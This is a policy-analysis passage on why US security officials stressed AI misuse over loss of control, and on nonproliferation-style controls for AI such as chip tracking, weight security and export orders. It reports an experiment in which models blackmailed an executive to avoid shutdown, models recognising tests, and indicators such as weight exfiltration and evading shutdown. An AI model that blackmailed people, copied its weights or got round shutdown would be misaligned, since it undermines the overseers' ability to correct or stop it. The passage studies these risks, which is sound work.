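*Catalyzing Crisis*, a CNAS primer, makes the fullest case for the second explanation. It warns that security professionals could overlook catastrophic risks because public discussion focused on either AI's existing harms, such as discrimination, or "cantankerous, future-oriented debates" about extinction. It calls catastrophic risks less speculative than extinction and notes that many are variants of dangers the government already treated as high priorities, such as biological attack and nuclear escalation. However, it finds no obvious way in which the AI systems of 2024 had significantly changed the risk of catastrophe in any one field.

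CNAS used "less speculative" to compare disasters by size. The smaller disaster must be at least as likely, because any disaster that ends civilisation also exceeds what a state can manage. If there is a 5 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and one such catastrophe in ten leads to extinction, the chance of extinction is 0.5 per cent, whether a terrorist or a machine started it. CNAS did not rank misuse above loss of control, and it listed loss of control and alignment among the technical problems that could contribute to a catastrophe. But an official who already linked misuse with catastrophe and loss of control with extinction could misread the phrase as ranking misuse higher.

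Security analysts may have accepted misuse first because it fell within their existing responsibilities. That would help explain why the State Department's nonproliferation bureau sought its report on AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT and before anyone had published an uplift trial. The classified tests that the White House assigned in 2024 also followed agencies' existing fields, and none had to cover autonomous behaviour. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists presented AI to policymakers partly as something that worsens risks they already knew, including the spread of CBRN weapons.

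Responsibility for a danger does less to explain what individual specialists believed. Al Mauroni had as strong a claim to the subject as almost anyone, and he was unconvinced. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he asks how likely it is that a loner with a high-school education could handle highly toxic materials safely, carry them to a public event and release them without anyone tracing the attack to him. The responsibility explanation fits chemical weapons as well as biological ones, though companies and their advisers have paid far more attention to pandemics.

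Once the armed forces began to depend on commercial AI models, a model that ignored its instructions became a problem for the people who buy and test military equipment. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to develop standard ways to assess AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. *Off Target* is addressed to these officials, and recommends that they treat alignment as a separate question when they buy a system and that they buy from at least two developers, so that one misaligned model can't compromise everything.

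### Did the evidence come first?

Officials accepted the risk of misuse before the first well-known uplift trials, so those trials can't explain why. Biden signed his order and 28 countries joined the Bletchley Declaration in the autumn of 2023. The evidence shown to early audiences was a company's private findings and a box of test tubes. The trials came months later and found no significant uplift.

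The explanation works better for hacking than for biology, because hacking is much easier to test. President Trump's order of June 2026 came soon after alarming results from Mythos. Analysts probably accepted biological misuse more readily than loss of control partly because they could imagine a decisive test, even before anyone had run one.

If testing matters, analysts should also have taken loss of control more seriously as experiments accumulated, and some did. *Off Target* draws on an Anthropic experiment from June 2025 in which researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and that the company intended to shut the model down. Leading models regularly chose blackmail. Other results showed models suspecting that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave signs of this more than 80 per cent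 of the time on some of Anthropic's alignment tests, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor.

CNAS acknowledges that the blackmail scenario was contrived and that models had so far behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use. But it argues that a failure under artificial conditions still limits how confident anyone can be about how models will behave in real ones.

Intelligence analysts watch for enemy attacks by agreeing in advance on the signs to look for, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applied this method to loss of control. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists indicators such as models copying their weights to outside servers or getting round a shutdown. It has five warning levels, and at level 0 nobody has observed any indicator in research, testing or normal operation. IST chose this format partly, according to its *Q&A*, to observe what is happening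 "versus dancing around hypotheticals".

Better tests may have persuaded analysts at think tanks, but they don't explain the White House's position. Officials named loss of control as a risk in 2023, when there was less evidence for it. In June 2025, the month of the blackmail experiment, the commerce secretary told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and his examples were all forms of misuse.

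### Rivalry with China

Most policies against misuse keep a capability away from particular people, while the best-known response to loss of control has been a call to slow AI development. A government that wants to stay ahead of China can more easily accept the policies against misuse, because it can vet customers, guard model weights and restrict chip exports without telling its own companies to slow down.

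The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in *Off Target*, comes close to stating this preference. In it, the Pentagon acknowledges the alignment problem but concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The same rivalry has shaped how think tanks present their advice. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) is subtitled *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership*. *Off Target* says the advantage will go to whoever can deploy reliable systems, which makes alignment a way to win. Chip exports have also allied security hawks with effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Both groups tend to favour controls on exports to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

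This explanation accounts well for which remedies governments accepted, but less well for which danger they focused on, since the attacker in the biological scenario is usually a terrorist rather than the Chinese state. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covered both misuse and problems of control.

Rivalry with China can even make analysts more willing to discuss accidents, as long as the accidents would start there. In 2023, Foreign Affairs published a warning that Beijing's haste over AI might lead to disaster, as its haste had before. *Catalyzing Crisis* describes the "outsized likelihood" of a catastrophe starting in China as perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. It attributes that likelihood to the Communist Party's haste, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of news about accidents. Analysts who find this plausible already accept that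 AI could cause a catastrophe nobody intended.

### Funders and companies

Donors and AI companies promoted the misuse scenario. Amodei asked senators to focus on it, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of the biosecurity work. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington calls the spread of effective altruist money and staff "an epic infiltration". The article describes the movement as fixated on the idea that AI and gene synthesis could together produce biological weapons.

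The donors who funded warnings about misuse were at least as interested in AI takeover. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Bordelon complained in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the network wanted "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda. Security officials heard about both risks from people with the same sponsors but responded more to misuse, so funding alone doesn't explain why they accepted it first.

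A subtler version is that promoters noticed which message worked and used it more. Amodei's written testimony described work on nearer dangers such as misuse as practice for later ones, which gives this some support. Money also affects which analysts have time to write. Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy, supported *Off Target*, so loss of control returned to the security literature in 2026 partly through the same funder. The State Department's October 2022 tender is harder to explain this way, because the government paid for that research itself.

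### Respectability

An official who warned about terrorists risked being wrong, but one who warned about machines taking over also risked ridicule. Security writers often distanced themselves from the idea of a machine takeover, as Foreign Affairs did with the phrase "robot uprising" and CNAS did with the word "cantankerous". Even the word "safety" became less common. In July 2024 CNAS held a panel of government security professionals on catastrophic AI risks as part of its "AI Safety and Stability" project, whose page is now titled *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. This is a small sign, but Britain's AI Safety Institute made the same change when it became the AI Security Institute.

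Research on the public suggests a similar pattern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, while more immediate harms raised concern. But those harms were lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, which don't resemble a biological attack, and the respondents weren't officials.

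Respectability is the hardest of the six explanations to test, because an idea becomes respectable partly by having evidence, experts and a government office behind it. AI takeover was not a taboo subject in 2023, since prime ministers and senators discussed it openly. Security analysts also considered bioterrorism despite the WMD Commission's failed forecast for 2013, so a poor record of prediction did not rule out a threat.

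Of the six explanations, existing responsibilities best account for why some offices acted so early, and rivalry with China best accounts for which remedies they would accept. Better evidence helps explain think tanks' recent interest in loss of control. The evidence for each explanation is circumstantial. Documents show what officials were willing to sign, but interviews with the people who drafted those documents would be a better guide to what persuaded them.

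IST has meanwhile applied the technique NTI used for biology, a crisis exercise, to loss of control. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at an AI laboratory. The organisers later added signs of foreign interference, so even a loss-of-control scenario came to include a possible human enemy.

### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention from present harms?

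Some critics reject the debate between misuse and loss of control because they think any talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Cigarette executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

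Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the warning about extinction, then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. He doubts the companies planned this together and thinks it more likely that each saw how well the message worked.

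The sequence suggests that one led to the other but doesn't prove it. Talk of catastrophe has also brought AI companies obligations they might have preferred to avoid, such as those in Biden's executive order and the EU's code of practice.

The best evidence against diversion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about existential risk, others headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group no headlines. The existential risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely throughout.

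One result weakly supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third, larger experiment.

The experiments address a claim about public opinion. Someone filling in a survey can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a congressional committee that spends a morning on pandemics can't spend that morning on discrimination. To test whether one risk diverts officials' attention from another, researchers would have to track hearings, staff and budgets over several years.

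A more general reply is that a large enough disaster deserves some attention even if it is unlikely. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* disputes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Some critics, such as Müller and Spielkamp in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to return to who is responsible for AI systems and the harm they do.

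In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) apply the same criticism to misuse. They argue that a fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons has drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI, above all for surveillance and choosing targets. They cite Israeli systems such as Lavender, which used personal data to help select targets in Gaza, and hold these systems partly responsible for many civilian deaths. Lavender was not a general-purpose model like ChatGPT, but defence contractors have since proposed using such models for similar work. Because developers train these models on personal information, Khlaaf and colleagues fear that an adversary could use them to find people to attack. They want developers to remove that information and suggest keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

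This is a stronger objection than Kayser-Bril's, because it concerns deaths and falls within the security community's own field. It also mirrors Arnold and Mauroni's complaint that imagined weapons crowd out existing ones. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the computation threshold in Biden's order missed nearly all the models that armed forces were using. The focus on CBRN weapons may not have caused that gap, since a government that wanted AI for its own forces already had a reason to leave those models out.

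## Which nonproliferation ideas were applied to AI, and how are they meant to work?

Security analysts who came to see AI as a weapons problem already knew the policies for stopping weapons from spreading. The most developed of these deal with nuclear weapons. Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed AI versions of nearly all the nuclear policies, and some of these proposals are now law. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control order against two AI models, which went offline worldwide.

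### How nuclear nonproliferation works

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large and expensive plant. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope bombs need, and weapon designers usually want about 90 per cent. The basic physics has been public for decades, so governments concentrate on controlling the material.

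States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors weigh and measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency estimates that a state could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so inspectors try to detect the loss of that much before anyone could turn the plutonium into a weapon.

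The main exporters of nuclear equipment have agreed on conditions for selling it. They did so after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. What specialists call physical protection, which includes fences, guards, vaults and background checks on staff, is meant to stop thieves rather than governments.

Under the treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The bargain has held better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. But Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb.

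### "The proliferation problem"

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, CNAS and other organisations, named the AI version of this worry "the proliferation problem". They meant that a dangerous ability is hard to contain once a frontier model has it. Running a copy of such a model costs little compared with training it. The ability can spread if the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or another developer builds an equivalent model.

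*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the fullest plan for dealing with this problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI companies. The three rely on threats of sabotage to restrain rival superpowers, but doubt that threats would restrain terrorists and small pariah states. For those they propose nonproliferation, which limits what attackers can do, regardless of their intentions.

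The table pairs the main weapons controls with their AI counterparts, including two that other people proposed.

| Weapons control | AI counterpart | What it should prevent | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for uranium and plutonium | Tracking advanced chips | Secret training of a powerful model | Partly in force, mainly against China |
| Guards, vaults and staff vetting | Protecting model weights | Theft of a finished model | Mostly company policy |
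| Suppliers' checks on buyers | Customer checks by cloud providers | Renting the chips instead of buying them | In force for some overseas data centres |
| Safety systems and access rules in plants and laboratories | Refusals, filters and access tiers | Use of a company's own model in an attack | Mostly company policy |
| Export controls on sensitive technology | Export controls on models | Foreign access to weights or to a running model | One rule repealed, one order lifted |
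| The treaty's offer of peaceful technology | "Chips for Peace" | States building AI outside the system | Proposal only |

### Chips in place of uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Only a few companies can make the chips, and inspectors can count them, which they can't do with ideas or data. Compute also predicts a model's ability well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between compute and scores on standard tests.

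Suppose a sect as rich as Aum Shinrikyo wanted to train a model of its own without safeguards. Under this plan it would run into several obstacles:

1. The seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer.
2. If the sect used a front company, officials who visited the declared site would find chips missing. Tamper-evident cameras would make it harder to fool them between visits.
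3. The smuggled chips could detect that they were in the wrong country and switch themselves off. They could also stop working if they failed to obtain a regular digital authorisation.
4. Officials would verify the disposal of any chip that its owner declared broken or obsolete, so nobody could quietly resell it.

The location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in Singapore sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres. A smuggler can only delay a reply, so they can't make a distant chip appear nearby. With several servers, Hendrycks and colleagues expect to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. They accept that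 some smuggled chips would still work.

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The latest version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. This rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up somewhere else. American companies can still ship chips to their own sites in these countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Commerce's summary of the rule mentions no location checks inside the chips.

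Licensing exists, but the more ambitious tracking remains mostly an idea. The Commerce Department wants to stop companies from China and other rival countries from training advanced models, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and hope that China will help. They compare such cooperation to the 1990s, when the United States paid to secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted anyone to steal them.

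### Guarding the weights

A thief who copies a finished model doesn't need to train one, and the owner may not notice, because the original is still there. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which Jeff Alstott co-wrote, defines five levels of protection by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and level 2 a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. Level 3 should stop ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, such as a criminal gang. Level 4 should stop a state team of about 100 with a year and $10 million, and level 5 a state's top-priority operation, with perhaps 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion.

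Hendrycks and colleagues would design security to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. That is roughly RAND's security level 3. They think a company that tried to keep out a superpower would do itself more harm than good. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. If the companies dismissed them, much of this talent would go abroad. They also argue that publishing a model may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because nobody can undo publication and it would put the model within reach of terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons.

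Most of the recommended measures are ordinary, such as two-factor authentication, better background checks, and giving only staff who need it access to model weights. A more unusual suggestion is for companies to announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights. A thief would then have to worry that using the stolen model might expose him, and the announcement might deter theft even if it were a bluff.

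Another defence relies on the size of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. If the company limits outbound traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy the model, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include a limit of this kind.

Companies mostly decide for themselves how well to protect weights. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models but doesn't specify a RAND security level. RAND's estimates of what attackers can do with a given budget may be out of date because they assume human hackers. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened test network at a median cost of $168. No staff were defending that network, but an attacker with $10,000 can probably do more now than RAND assumed in 2024.

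These measures don't help if the developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree not to allow the release of open-weight models that match an expert virologist, though no such agreement exists. They cite as a precedent the Biological Weapons Convention, which rival powers signed because nobody could be sure of controlling a disease.

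### Checking who rents the chips

An attacker who can't buy chips can rent them from cloud providers, which sell time on their machines over the internet. A Chinese company could therefore use American chips in Malaysia without bringing any into China.

The November rule is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides significant compute to companies from certain countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies these as Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centres must find out who owns their customers, so a start-up in Singapore with a parent company in Shanghai counts as Chinese. The licence requirement doesn't apply to recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies, because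 Commerce doesn't think they pose the same threat.

In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a broader check that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which its AI provisions were based.

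Both policies work best against someone who needs a lot of compute. A provider can easily notice a customer who wants 10,000 chips for three months, but it has much less reason to question one who rents eight chips for a weekend to run a model that anyone can download.

### Refusals, filters and access tiers

Most would-be attackers do not need to steal or train a model, because they can open an account with an AI company. Hendrycks and colleagues compare safeguards inside models to chemical plants that automatically neutralise a dangerous substance if someone tries to remove it without permission, and to DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

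A well-protected model has several safeguards against someone seeking help with a nerve agent. Developers train it to refuse such requests. Separate filters check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. "Circuit breakers" interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. The company can also close the account, and if it verifies identities, the user can't easily open another. A virologist with a legitimate need could prove who she is and get fuller access, much as laboratories must justify requests for dangerous pathogens.

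Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any of these barriers to be reliable alone. If refusals, filters and account checks each missed one dangerous request in ten, and failed independently, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. But the same trick may defeat both the refusals and the filters. If those two always failed together, one request in a hundred would get through.

They also want the government to test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is secret. Unlike a nuclear regulator, the government would not license developers, because good practice changes every year and few officials could keep up. Instead, a developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. This would give companies a financial reason to keep improving their safeguards without waiting for instructions.

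AI companies have adopted most of the technical measures voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, uses access tiers, letting anyone use Fable but requiring organisations to apply for Mythos. In June 2026 the US government intervened in that arrangement.

### Export controls on the models themselves

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the first attempt to control AI models as exports. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on chips and on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad, but open-weight models were exempt.

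Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that the rule was still legally in effect, although many people had taken the announcement for a repeal. Commerce repealed it in November 2026, so the United States had a control on model weights for 22 months and never enforced it.

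Officials meanwhile turned to a quicker tool, export controls. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

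Commerce used a type of letter that lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces this power to controls on exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and notes that Commerce had often used it to block chip sales to China. The order therefore used a nonproliferation tool, but officials did not justify it on nonproliferation grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a provision on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

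David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards with a method that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which GPT-5.5 could also find.

It was also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. The weights are the most obvious candidate, but they never leave the company's servers. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem. Commerce could instead try to control dangerous answers, on the theory that instructions for a cyberattack are a controlled technology. The order went further than either approach and covered any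 use of the models. Export law had not traditionally treated using software over the internet as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that.

On 26 June Commerce let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, after deciding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, Tech Policy Press reported. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that by 1 July Fable was open to the public worldwide and Anthropic was working with the government to extend Mythos to more partners.

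The order may have had a more lasting effect on other companies. On the day Commerce eased it, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released them more widely once officials approved. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no company can regard such requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Trump's order of 2 June had expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

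The argument rests on only two cases, but it is plausible because a company can lose weeks of sales to an order it has little time to contest. Nuclear suppliers publish a list of what they control, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that outsiders don't know which AI models the government's testing framework covers, or whether companies that take part are still allowed to share their models with foreign governments.

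### Distillation as a leak

A developer can also copy some of a rival model's abilities without access to its weights, through a method called distillation. The developer sends the rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, at a fraction of the cost of developing the original. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

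In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), their advisory, describes a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass on requests and hide where they come from. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about this.

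They advised American companies to watch for unusual accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and to share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. They also suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on those answers would be less useful. The risk is that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

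The agencies describe harm to American technological leadership, and the abilities they list are mostly in programming, reasoning and writing. But distillation also matters for misuse. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Reflection treated as already available to attackers. A distilled model doesn't come with the original company's filters, account checks or staff. Whether it also picks up knowledge useful for weapons depends on what its makers asked the original model, and a company that blocks dangerous answers keeps them from distillers too.

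Distillation could also affect the legal argument over Anthropic's models. If enough questions can reproduce much of a model, Commerce could argue that letting foreigners use it amounts to releasing it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this would probably fail, because export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it.

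### Sharing the benefits

All these measures deny something to somebody, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave countries a reason to join. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and describes a proposal to copy this part as well. Cullen O'Keefe, who had also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*, published "Chips for Peace" in 2024. He named it after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Participating states would make three commitments:

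- to regulate frontier AI at home
- to share its benefits widely
- to jointly restrict supplies of chips and other essentials to states that stay out

This would hinder an attacker only indirectly. If most countries joined in order to get chips and the benefits of AI, a terrorist group would have fewer places to buy smuggled hardware or use an unregulated model. Hendrycks and colleagues include no such offer in their nonproliferation plan. They expect states to cooperate because they all fear terrorists.

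No government has adopted "Chips for Peace". The history Hatz reviews suggests that such an offer has to look fair. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. According to one account Hatz cites, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded only after both superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

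The nearest thing to benefit-sharing in practice is access to American models. At their June 2026 summit, the G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which Chatham House expects to worry the countries left out. Even close allies had reason to doubt such an offer. Earlier that month, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the order from Washington ended that access within days.

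## Where does the nonproliferation comparison fail, and what is proposed instead?

Nuclear controls depend on guarding materials that very few people can make. Critics of nonproliferation for AI argue that no ingredient of AI is that hard to get, so controls would have to become more intrusive every year and some people would still get around them. Most of these critics take misuse seriously, but they would rather make hospitals, power companies and cities harder to harm. They disagree with supporters of controls mainly over how long controls can delay the spread of dangerous AI.

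### How AI differs from uranium

AI has thousands of ordinary uses, whereas nuclear technology has one use that dominates world politics. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Governments could restrict nuclear technology tightly with tolerable disruption, but equally tight restrictions on AI would affect most industries. Horowitz and Kahn add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. This comparison somewhat understates the risk from AI, since physicists take many years to train and can't be copied quickly as AI systems can.

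They also argue that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. This is a good objection to treating rivalry between states as a nuclear arms race. It is weaker when applied to terrorism, because a model's value to a terrorist may rise sharply once it can supply the last missing step.

Model weights also differ from plutonium in that they can be copied, so recovering a stolen file doesn't ensure that the thief no longer has it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the top open-weight models are about 1 terabyte, small enough to fit on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. He warns that a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might still be unable to prove it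 to its rivals.

Governments ran the early nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies lead in AI and earn money by getting their models to as many customers as possible. A government that wants to restrict AI must therefore either win the companies' cooperation or fight them. AI has also had no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. Several of the scholars whose work Hatz reviewed observe that the bombing produced a consensus about nuclear danger, and that there is still no such consensus about AI.

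Chips are the AI input most like uranium, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch firm. But chips aren't radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to detect, and smugglers have already taken large numbers into China. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to.

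The more basic problem is that access to chips limits training much more than use. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, while only a few can run it. An inspector who found every large data centre would still miss a small group running a downloaded model in a rented office.

### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

The best argument against long-term nonproliferation rests on the fact that even training gets cheaper. Helen Toner published it in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two possible policy aims. A frontier target concerns only the most advanced systems at any given time. A fixed-capability target means keeping a given level of ability out of the wrong hands, however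 cheap that level becomes.

Policies against terrorism need to target a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help a novice make smallpox is just as dangerous after a better model comes out.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would cover more people every year and work less well.

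Some arithmetic shows how quickly this could happen with AI. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. Better methods then reduce the compute required, and better chips reduce the price of compute. An estimate from 2024, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses, has the compute requirement falling 2.83-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), from a research group that tracks the industry, finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. Together these reduce the cost 4.2-fold a year:

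2.83 × 1.49 ≈ 4.2

The model would cost about $1.3 million to match after three years and about $75,000 after five.

More recent estimates suggest a faster fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

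| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost, with better chips | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the 2026 range) | 3.0-fold | $34 million | $3.8 million |
| 2.83-fold (2024 estimate) | 4.2-fold | $24 million | $1.3 million |
| 10-fold (2026 best guess) | 14.9-fold | $6.7 million | $30,000 |
| 50-fold (high end of the 2026 range) | 74.5-fold | $1.3 million | $240 |

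MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts that the compute requirement will fall about 20-fold in a year, with a range of 2 to 200. These trends should not be extended very far, because at the 2026 best guess the $100 million model would cost $136 after five years, which is hard to believe.

A small group may also gain less than the averages suggest. According to Epoch AI, much of the improvement may come from better training data, including data produced by stronger models, and a terrorist group would have to get hold of that data. Some methods also help more at larger scale, so a group with few chips would miss part of the benefit. In one comparison, a newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

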